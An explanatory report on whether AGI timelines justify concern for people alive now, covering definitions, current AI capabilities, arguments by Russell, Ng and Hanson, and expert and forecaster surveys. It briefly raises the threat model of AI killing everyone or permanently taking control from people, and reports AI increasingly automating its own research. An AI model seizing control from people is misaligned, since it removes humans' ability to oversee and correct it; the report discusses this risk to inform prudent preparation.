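# Whether AI progress justifies concern within a single human lifetime

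## What is being asked and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are trying to build AI that can do nearly all such work. Some researchers think such AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Others consider this speculation. The disagreement is unresolved, and nobody knows whether or when such AI will arrive.

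The question is whether a person living today should be concerned about an AI catastrophe when its date is uncertain and its danger unconfirmed. Many people grant that one may happen but set the matter aside because they think it is probably decades away. For someone already alive, that reasoning is less clearly sound than it looks. The date will become known with time, but the danger could stay unconfirmed until it is too late to do anything about it, so waiting to find out may not be the cautious option.

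The answer depends on four judgements, each of which builds on the one before:

1. When might such AI arrive?
2. Would it arrive within one's own life?
3. If it arrived, how likely is it that things would end badly?
4. What would it cost to be wrong, in either direction?

It is useful to keep the judgements separate because two people can be equally unworried for different reasons. One may think that the AI will come in ten years and be harmless, while the other thinks that it would be deadly but is two centuries away. Evidence that the AI would be dangerous could worry the first person without changing the other's mind. The second judgement yields a lifetime chance (the probability that the AI arrives while a given person is still alive) and the third a conditional risk (the probability of catastrophe if it arrives). If these were 60% and 5%, to use invented figures, their product would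 be 3%. That slightly overstates the person's chance of living to see a catastrophe, since the catastrophe might come years after the AI did. Whether 3% is a lot depends on the fourth judgement. This report uses a person who is 40 in December 2026 as its example throughout.

### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. This includes accountancy, law, research and management but not plumbing, so AGI could exist while robots are still bad at physical tasks. AGI has arrived once a system can do the work, even if firms take years to hand it over.

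Other writers set a different threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, require only that a system match or beat people at most economically valuable work. Some surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, machines that outperform people at every task. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the wording moved the median answer by 69 years, from 2047 for machines of that sort to 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

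Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI would match a skilled chemist, while a superintelligence would surpass the best chemist by as much as chess programs now surpass the world champion. Many arguments for catastrophe concern superintelligence, because people might well contain a machine that was only their equal, though a million fast copies of it might be harder to contain. How long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence is disputed, so a predicted date for AGI does not establish when the danger would arise.

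Catastrophe here means human extinction, or permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. The term excludes mass unemployment. It also excludes a cyberattack that blacks out a continent, and even a war that kills tens of millions, as long as the survivors can rebuild and still decide what happens next. Extinction would kill the 40-year-old, but she might survive a loss of control and even live comfortably under machines that people can no longer overrule. Some would refuse to call that a catastrophe, but the definition includes it because people could not regain control if their lives got worse.

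### A timeline is a spread, not a date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. A complete timeline assigns probabilities to different years, but people usually quote a single date. That date is most often the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The figures below are invented.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Age of the person who is 40 in December 2026 |
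|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 44 |
| 2035 | 15% | 49 |
| 2040 | 28% | 54 |
| 2050 | 50% | 64 |
| 2070 | 72% | 84 |

A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2050 may also give it a 15% chance of arriving by 2035, but most people who hear "about 2050" will assume that nothing will happen for 24 years. Another forecaster could have the same median but feel sure that AGI will arrive between 2045 and 2055. The two would disagree about whether anyone should prepare before 2035, but someone who heard only their median dates wouldn't know that.

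The spread is also lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so half of the probability falls within the next 24 years, while the other half extends over the rest of the century and beyond, including some probability that AGI never arrives. This is one reason to quote a median instead of an average. If a forecaster assigns any probability to "never", the average date is undefined, but the median still exists as long as that probability is below one half.

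### Two ways to be wrong

In this report, the danger is real if AGI would bring a catastrophe unless people took special precautions, and not real if ordinary care would be enough. Nobody can yet tell which is true, and people have to act anyway. They could make the mistake of skipping special precautions that are needed or of taking ones that are not.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
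|---|---|---|
| **People treat it as real** | Warranted precaution | False alarm: costly action against a danger that was not there |
| **People treat it as absent** | Miss: a real danger, treated as if it were not there | Warranted calm |

Doctors who read scans call these two errors the false positive and the false negative. A doctor who sends patients for surgery on weaker signs will miss fewer tumours but operate on more healthy people, and only a better scan reduces both errors. The same trade-off applies to AI, where only research into the danger can reduce both. But the doctor has records of thousands of earlier patients, which show how often each sign meant a tumour. There are no earlier arrivals of AGI to learn from, so any probability anyone assigns to the left-hand column rests on argument and indirect evidence.

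The outcome also won't always show who was right. When a precaution works, nothing happens, so it looks just like a false alarm to an onlooker. A miss can also do no harm, through luck or because other people took precautions. The table doesn't show which mistake is worse, since that depends on the consequences of each and on how likely the danger is to be real.

### Concern and alarm

Much of the resistance to worrying about AI seems to come from confusing concern with alarm, which require very different amounts of evidence. Concern means paying attention and preparing. A concerned person follows the evidence, considers AI when she votes, perhaps supports safety research, and works out in advance what would change her mind. Alarm means making large sacrifices on the presumption of danger, as when a 45-year-old spends her pension savings because she expects no old age, or a government bans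 a whole line of technology.

The difference lies in what someone gives up, not in how frightened they are. Some cases are unclear, since a move into safety research could be either, depending on the career it replaces. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, someone who emptied their pension has lost far more than someone who spent a few evenings reading. A probability high enough to justify the reading may therefore be much too low to justify the withdrawal.

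Defence planners already work on something like this basis. According to Sarma and colleagues, they may disagree about how probable a contingency is, but they develop responses without waiting for agreement. They ask whether a scenario is plausible and consequential, and whether it would demand preparation. Even planners who think a war over Taiwan is unlikely prepare for one. The comparison only partly fits private citizens, because a defence ministry has staff for dozens of contingencies, while a 40-year-old with a job and children must fit even a small amount of concern around other claims on her time. Sarma and colleagues also allow that two people who accept the same forecast may respond differently because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ.

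One of their recommendations, which suits individuals as well as agencies, is to name in advance the observations that would force a reassessment. They give two examples for anyone who expects AGI to be far off: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry a task through many steps with little supervision, now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks could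 no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours, or two working days. In November an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models complete tasks that take skilled people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

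This does not mean that an AI can take over a week of somebody's job. AGI, as defined above, has not arrived. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates built on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those that AI manages in real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

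AI has gone further in mathematics, the domain where a computer can check results most strictly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The work took months of repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann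 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The proof also illustrates how much can happen in the part of a forecast's range that a single date leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who noted that a week earlier forecasters still put the result at 2035. One early result does not prove them wrong, since their forecast may well have given 2026 some small chance, and people remember milestones that came early better than those that came late.

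AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November the figure was 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code, and the share of lines AI writes doesn't measure its share of the decisions. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, reported in September in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), is probably more telling.

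On these figures, AI has reached neither of RAND's two tripwires. A working week is less than several weeks, and 26% is less than half, even if "leads" and "substantially automates" mean the same thing. But AI already appears to be speeding up its own development. METR conducted an assessment inside Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as disclosed in the notice at the head of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic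 in October 2026* (2026).

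## The argument that thirty years is soon enough

Someone who distrusts the evidence of acceleration might still put AGI about thirty years away and conclude that it is somebody else's problem. The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. AGI is likely enough to arrive within about thirty years to affect what people should do now.
2. Most people now living will still be alive then.
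3. Its arrival would put everyone alive at risk of catastrophe.
4. Work that would reduce the risk can start now, and much of it takes a long time.

If all four hold, people alive today have reason, for their own sake, to want that work to begin soon. The 40-year-old would be 70 in December 2056. Most 40-year-olds in rich countries live past that age, and if she pays into a pension, she is already planning for it.

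Scott Alexander's 2015 case for early safety work, summarised in *SSC Discussion*, is an older argument of this kind that gives no date. It starts from the premise that people will eventually build human-level AI unless they destroy themselves first. It then argues that AI far above human level would follow, and that humanity's existence would depend on that AI's goals. "Eventually" could mean 2400. Specifying thirty years adds a claim that could be wrong, but it makes the argument about people who are alive now.

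*The basic argument for AI safety* requires only a small probability that superintelligence arrives soon. It argues that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A critic replies that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one is very small. This reply assumes that every decade is equally likely, but this decade is unusual because AI agents now finish tasks that take skilled people a working week.

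The claim about timing used to be the hardest to defend. Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, recalled in 2025 the debate before ChatGPT's release. People with "short" timelines said that very advanced AI might come within our lifetimes, perhaps in 10 or 20 years, and that preparing for it could take as long. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and wanted to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Toner thinks it was a sensible debate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad timelines* (2026) that many defenders of long timelines have since moved to 10 or 20 years. Outside the field, opinion has moved less. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed and said "Not in our lifetimes" when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

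### Why it needs no weight on future generations

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is among the most important things anyone can do. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, often treat AI safety as a longtermist cause. A newcomer may then have to follow disputes about whether it is bad if possible people never exist, or whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh everything else, before the discussion reaches AI.

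None of the four premises is about people not yet born, so the argument works on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of the more than eight billion people who already exist. If the risk to a person now living is a few per cent, ordinary prudence justifies concern, as it does with house fires, without the need to multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives.

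Counting only people alive today leaves out much of what a longtermist would count. Extinction in 2056 might take fifteen years of life from the 40-year-old, and a longtermist would add every generation that could have followed. The argument also doesn't show that she has a selfish reason to work on the problem, because one person's effort barely changes the risk to her own life, as with climate change. If she does work on it, she is acting mostly for other people, though all of them may be alive today.

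### Russell's email from the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Henshall retells it in a profile for *Time*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

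The story of the approaching aliens has been told with different arrival times. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article that Hawking wrote with Russell and two physicists, has them arriving in "a few decades" and humanity promising to leave the lights on. They arrive in 50 years in Harris's 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, and in 30 in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Russell expected a longer wait for AI, giving his own timeline as about eighty years in a passage of *Human Compatible* that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. The story is meant to show that a long wait is a poor excuse for ignoring a visitor who is certainly coming, so it doesn't depend on thirty years being the right number.

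The weak point in the alien analogy is the word "certainly". The email leaves no doubt that the aliens are coming or that they are more powerful than people. Those are the two largest doubts about AGI, and nobody has had such an email about it. Hanson thinks the real warning is much vaguer, that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time and we'll slowly learn more about it. That was a fairer description in 2020 than it is now, when several companies are openly trying to build AGI and sell early versions of it. The analogy is also misleading because AGI, unlike an alien fleet, will arrive only if people build it, so they could at least conceivably delay it.

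Russell's view had changed by 2023. He told Henshall that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. He was encouraged by an open letter that March, in which more than 30,000 people called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and said humanity had "returned to the office".

### Lead time

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long people will need to prepare as well as on when it will occur. If AGI will arrive in thirty years, preparation that takes five years can wait, but preparation that takes thirty has to start now.

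Since nobody knows T or L, the practical question is how much a delay raises the chance of being late. In the invented timeline used earlier, AGI is 28% likely by the end of 2040 and 50% likely by the end of 2050. Suppose preparation takes 14 years. If work starts now, it will finish at the end of 2040, with a 28% chance that AGI arrives first. If it starts ten years from now, it will finish at the end of 2050, and the chance rises to 50%. A society that waits those ten years because the median date is 24 years off nearly doubles its chance of being late, and it may well see nothing alarming in the meantime.

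For the technical work, L is a guess. Harris says we have no idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. There is more evidence about how long the political work takes. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio answers people who want to put off regulation because they think AGI is decades away. He writes that we don't know when AGI will arrive, and that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, admits that before ChatGPT he and most of his colleagues expected AI with its abilities to be decades away.

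Expertise also takes time to build. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, as many did when they closed their borders within weeks in 2020, so the decades Bengio describes aren't inevitable. But a treaty needs the consent of rivals, and Ord expects a government that waits until the last moment to have only knee-jerk measures left.

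### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the sceptics' best-known comparison in 2015, when he was building AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he was still making the comparison and thought sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years.

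Russell first argues that preparation takes time. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also rejects the comparison with moving billions of people to Mars, because nobody is trying to do that, whereas the world is already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

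Harris goes further and calls any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", which is too strong. If AGI were hundreds of years away, nobody alive today would be at risk from it, and the lifetime argument would give them no reason to work on it. Ng mostly disagrees with the forecast. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years can't use his comparison, because it depends on AGI being centuries away.

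Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, treated even a few decades as too far off to worry about. He surveyed specialists in 2016, and 67.5% of them thought that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that they saw no threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this logic people should ignore climate change as well. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and was worried. They also cite Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a development considered unforeseeable can arrive with little warning. It doesn't show that experts usually err in that direction, and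 many confidently promised inventions have never appeared.

### Leaving it to people who will know more

Hanson's better objection is that worrying about superintelligence decades ahead is like worrying about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Anyone warned then could have done little of use. Engineers have almost always waited until they had a fairly concrete idea of a system's design before working out how to stop it failing. Hanson sees no reason to treat AI differently, so he would collect general resources and wait.

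Events since then partly support Hanson. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone designing detailed safeguards then had to guess what kind of system they would apply to. But Hanson also assumed that people would know a lot more a decade before AGI arrived. If AGI comes by the mid-2030s, that decade has already begun, though Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a plan to start ten years beforehand is hard to follow.

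Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says "later" should have a schedule for what to do and how long before the aliens land to start doing it. Someone without one is probably just procrastinating. In 2017 he could also point to three published research programmes as evidence that there was already something to do.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the kind of work is specified. In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Ord sorts efforts to reduce existential risk by when they are most valuable. The further off a problem is, the more likely people are to work on the wrong thing, which favours leaving detailed work until late. But a small field is easier to steer than a large one, and people who acquire skills or recruit others early have longer to benefit. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so extra money at the end can't make up for a late start. Hanson's objection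 counts against designing safeguards for machines that nobody can yet describe, but it hardly applies to training people and building institutions, which look a lot like his own "general resources".

### Distance, dates and who lives to see it

Many people could accept all of this and still feel very little. Harris says he can't summon an appropriate emotional response himself. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2021), the astronomer Martin Rees contrasts medieval cathedral builders, who knew they would never see their work finished, with modern planners, who look ahead a few decades at most. He attributes the difference to the pace of change. The builders expected their grandchildren to live much as they did, and it is harder to plan for a world one can't picture.

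Still, people can care less about a distant harm without ignoring it. Economists use a discount rate to measure how much less a later harm counts. At 3% a year, a harm thirty years away counts for 41% as much as the same harm today, so a serious risk would remain serious. The 40-year-old already makes sacrifices to avoid being poor at 70. She does have one sound reason to mind a later catastrophe less, since she would lose perhaps fifteen years of life if she died at 70, compared with nearly forty if she died at 45.

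The boldest version of the lifetime argument is that timelines are a distraction, because it makes no difference whether superintelligence arrives in 5 years or 20 as long as one is alive when it does. This phrasing can reasonably persuade people who balk at any particular number of years, since "in your lifetime" is a weaker claim than "by 2035", though it covers a longer period for a listener of 20 than for one of 70. The date may have little bearing on whether someone should care, but it greatly affects what they should do and probably affects the danger itself, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

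Ord's example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at 1 in 5, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Doctorates and new research fields also depend on having enough time. *Views on when AGI comes* urges people to do some work that would be useful only if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most people should instead prepare for early arrival, because it is more dangerous and the preparation tends to stay useful if AGI comes late.

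*Enough about AI timelines* (2025), by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues for measures that make sense under almost any timeline. She has seen people drop promising projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. That is a good reason not to change plans with every new forecast, but students choosing between a doctorate and a lobbying campaign still need to know roughly whether they have three years or thirty.

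More than a million people die every week, so some people will die before AGI arrives. Few people who are 75 now will live to 2056. The possibility of dying first lowers the 40-year-old's chance of seeing AGI but leaves it well above zero. For a 75-year-old, the argument mostly has to rest on concern for someone younger, such as a five-year-old grandchild. The grandchild is already alive, so this doesn't appeal to future generations, as concern for a great-grandchild not yet conceived would.

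### At sixty years and at a hundred

| AGI arrives in | Age of the person who is 40 in December 2026 | Age of a child born in December 2026 | Weight of the harm at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (2056) | 70 | 30 | 41% |
| 60 years (2086) | 100 | 60 | 17% |
| 100 years (2126) | 140 | 100 | 5% |

If the machines arrive in sixty years, the argument is about people who are young today. Most people now living will have died by then, almost certainly including the 40-year-old, though her children may still be alive. *Superintelligence Is On The Horizon*, whose author was born in the early 2000s, observes that many people alive today would witness even an arrival late in the century. That is right, but they would have had decades to prepare, and Hanson's advice to wait looks much better when the machines are that far off.

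A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that serious work should start now even if superhuman AI were certain to be a century away, because giving it the right values looks so hard. The commenter may be right about the lead time, but almost nobody alive today will be alive in a hundred years, so the work would mostly protect people who are not yet born. The case for it would have to rest on concern for future generations, though perhaps only the ordinary concern that makes people want to leave behind a habitable climate.

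Even someone whose median estimate for AGI is 2126 might give it a 15% chance of arriving by 2056, and the thirty-year argument still applies to them, but with less force. It fails completely only for someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive within the lifetime of anyone alive today, and it is hard to see what could make a person that sure.

### What the argument takes for granted

The lifetime argument assumes that AGI would be dangerous, but facts about dates and lifespans can't settle whether it would be. The stories about aliens and asteroids assume danger from the start, and a reader who finds them convincing may not notice that they give no reason to think AGI is dangerous. If ordinary care would be enough to make AGI safe, its arrival within one's lifetime might be very good news, and thirty years would be a long time to wait for the cures it could bring.

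The argument supports starting now but leaves open how much anyone should do, and people who accept something like it have asked for very different things. In *Human Compatible* Russell quotes, with approval, Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on preliminary parts of the problem, without any panic or bans. Hanson objects that Russell goes on to ask for far more, since he wants the whole field to give up building machines that pursue fixed objectives. Harris wanted something like a Manhattan Project. The leader of PauseAI US wants frontier development to stop until it is safe to continue. A worldwide halt would cost thousands of times as much as a few researchers' salaries.

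## What surveys and forecasting panels say about when

The lifetime argument depends on AGI having a fair chance of arriving within about thirty years. Nobody can measure that chance, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The median answers published since 2023 range from about 2030 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from differences in who answered, what exactly they predicted, when they answered and how researchers turned their answers into a single date.

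### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to a sample of the American public and to about 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In the eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

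In that survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that could do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This is mostly stricter than AGI as defined above, since a skilled accountant need not be in the top tenth of accountants, and a system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count. A footnote to the results defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

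The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so multiplying each of their percentages by 80% gives the overall chance.

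| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A newspaper could accurately report that experts' median date for AGI is 2050, and most readers would take that to mean a 50% chance by then. The panel's figure is nearer 40%, and on a straight line between the rows it reaches 50% in about 2057. The 40-year-old would be 64 in 2050 and 71 in 2057. (The multiplication is approximate, because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.)

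The panelists were also predicting when more than half of a group would say that AGI exists. That question at least has a clear answer, while most questions about AGI have no agreed way of being settled. But the majority could take years to recognize AGI after it exists, particularly if experts argue over the last few occupations. A panelist who expected such a delay should have given a later date than the one on which she expected AGI to exist.

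The 26 years between the quartiles reflect both each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its first waves. Because each expert is unsure, identifying the one who is right would still leave much of the uncertainty.

### Crowds, safety leaders and company staff

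The panel's dates are later than those from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and people with better records are given more weight. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The median was September 2032 in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March.

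Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) have changed their estimates a lot. In 2020 their median was about 50 years away. In February 2025 it was April 2030, and they put half of their probability between October 2026 and April 2038. Over the next year they moved their median more than two years later, although AI was improving quickly.

The definition may be partly responsible. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the system must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and convince judges in conversation that it is human. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind software and has little to do with whether AI can replace an office worker. It also considers the definition too lax in leaving out long projects and new scientific ideas,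 so a system could pass while being unable to do most remote jobs.

Also in February 2026, a survey asked 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, when they expected AGI. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, the same as on Metaculus. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both groups largely consist of people who already find AI unusually important. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off is less likely to make a career of preventing the disasters it might cause, and so less likely to be invited. One critic of the survey pointed out that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that AGI is near tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and wouldn't attend a summit on existential security.

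Selection also makes a group look more certain than the field is. About half of the safety leaders' median dates fell between 2032 and 2037. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the middle half of the dates ran from around 2045 to after 2120. The safety leaders' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, though they may be, since people who have thought about a question for years sometimes know more about it.

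The same difficulty arises with people who work at AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

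Company staff see systems before anyone else. They also chose their employer, and many stand to gain financially if investors share their expectations. All three factors would make their forecast dates earlier than other people's, and a survey can't measure how much each contributes. 80,000 Hours would discount but not dismiss company leaders' forecasts of AGI in two to five years, because those leaders have been too optimistic but still among the most accurate about recent progress.

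Two groups of excellent forecasters, using the same Metaculus definition of AGI, gave similar probabilities for dates nearly twenty years apart. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. The following year Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record and a much deeper interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT accounts for some of the gap, since Samotsvety's own dates had been considerably later in 2022. The rest probably reflects who joins a team like Samotsvety, but the forecasts don't show whether its members were better informed or just more enthusiastic about AI.

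### Why "every task" comes 69 years before "every job"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of a broader sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will outperform people at every task. For the automation of every occupation, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier is between the two 50% dates.

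The answers to the two questions differ more than the questions themselves. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers received the first question and others the second. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so on a strict reading the dates should be about the same.

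Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including the years that firms would take to hand the work over to machines. Some respondents may well have read it that way too. But the question was about when machines "could be built", which doesn't depend on whether anyone adopts them. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that would stay human even if machines were better at every task. It also says they may not have thought very hard about the question.

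The same survey contains evidence for that last possibility. Its median respondent gave a 25% chance of AI that beats people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers seem to conflict, since AI research is made up of tasks, and the respondents do that research for a living. The occupation question also came at the end of a list of particular jobs. Someone who has just pictured each of those jobs in detail has had more chances to think of an obstacle than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

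The gap appears in more than one year's survey. It was 77 years in 2016, when the medians were 2061 and 2138, and the figures that Sarma and colleagues give for 2022 imply a gap of just over a century, from 2060 to 2164. Most respondents were new each time, so something in the wording reliably produces the gap. Alexander compares this with a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the American military than supported letting "homosexuals" do so. Wording affects people who make up an answer on the spot, but not people with firm views. Most of these researchers specialise in something like computer vision or robot arms and have no particular reason to have worked out a date for AGI.

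The every-task date is the better guide to whether AGI will arrive in one's lifetime, because AGI concerns what a system can do. The every-task definition is even stricter than AGI, since it includes physical tasks. Still, anyone who quotes 2047 ought to mention 2116, because both dates came from the same profession in the same autumn and only 2047 falls within the 40-year-old's likely lifespan.

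The change over time may be more informative than either date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the every-task median moved 13 years earlier and the every-job median 48 years earlier. The samples don't match exactly, because AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two. People who are excited or worried about AI may also be more likely to reply. Alexander puts the response rate at 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Grace, in *FAQ*, defends the method as much stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers, and points to a larger survey with a response rate of only 4%.

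### From many answers to one date

AI Impacts asked some people by what year a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and others how likely it was to be reached by a given year. The answers should agree, but in 2016 they often didn't. Researchers asked for a year gave AI an even chance of meeting the image classification milestone by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it an even chance by 2026.

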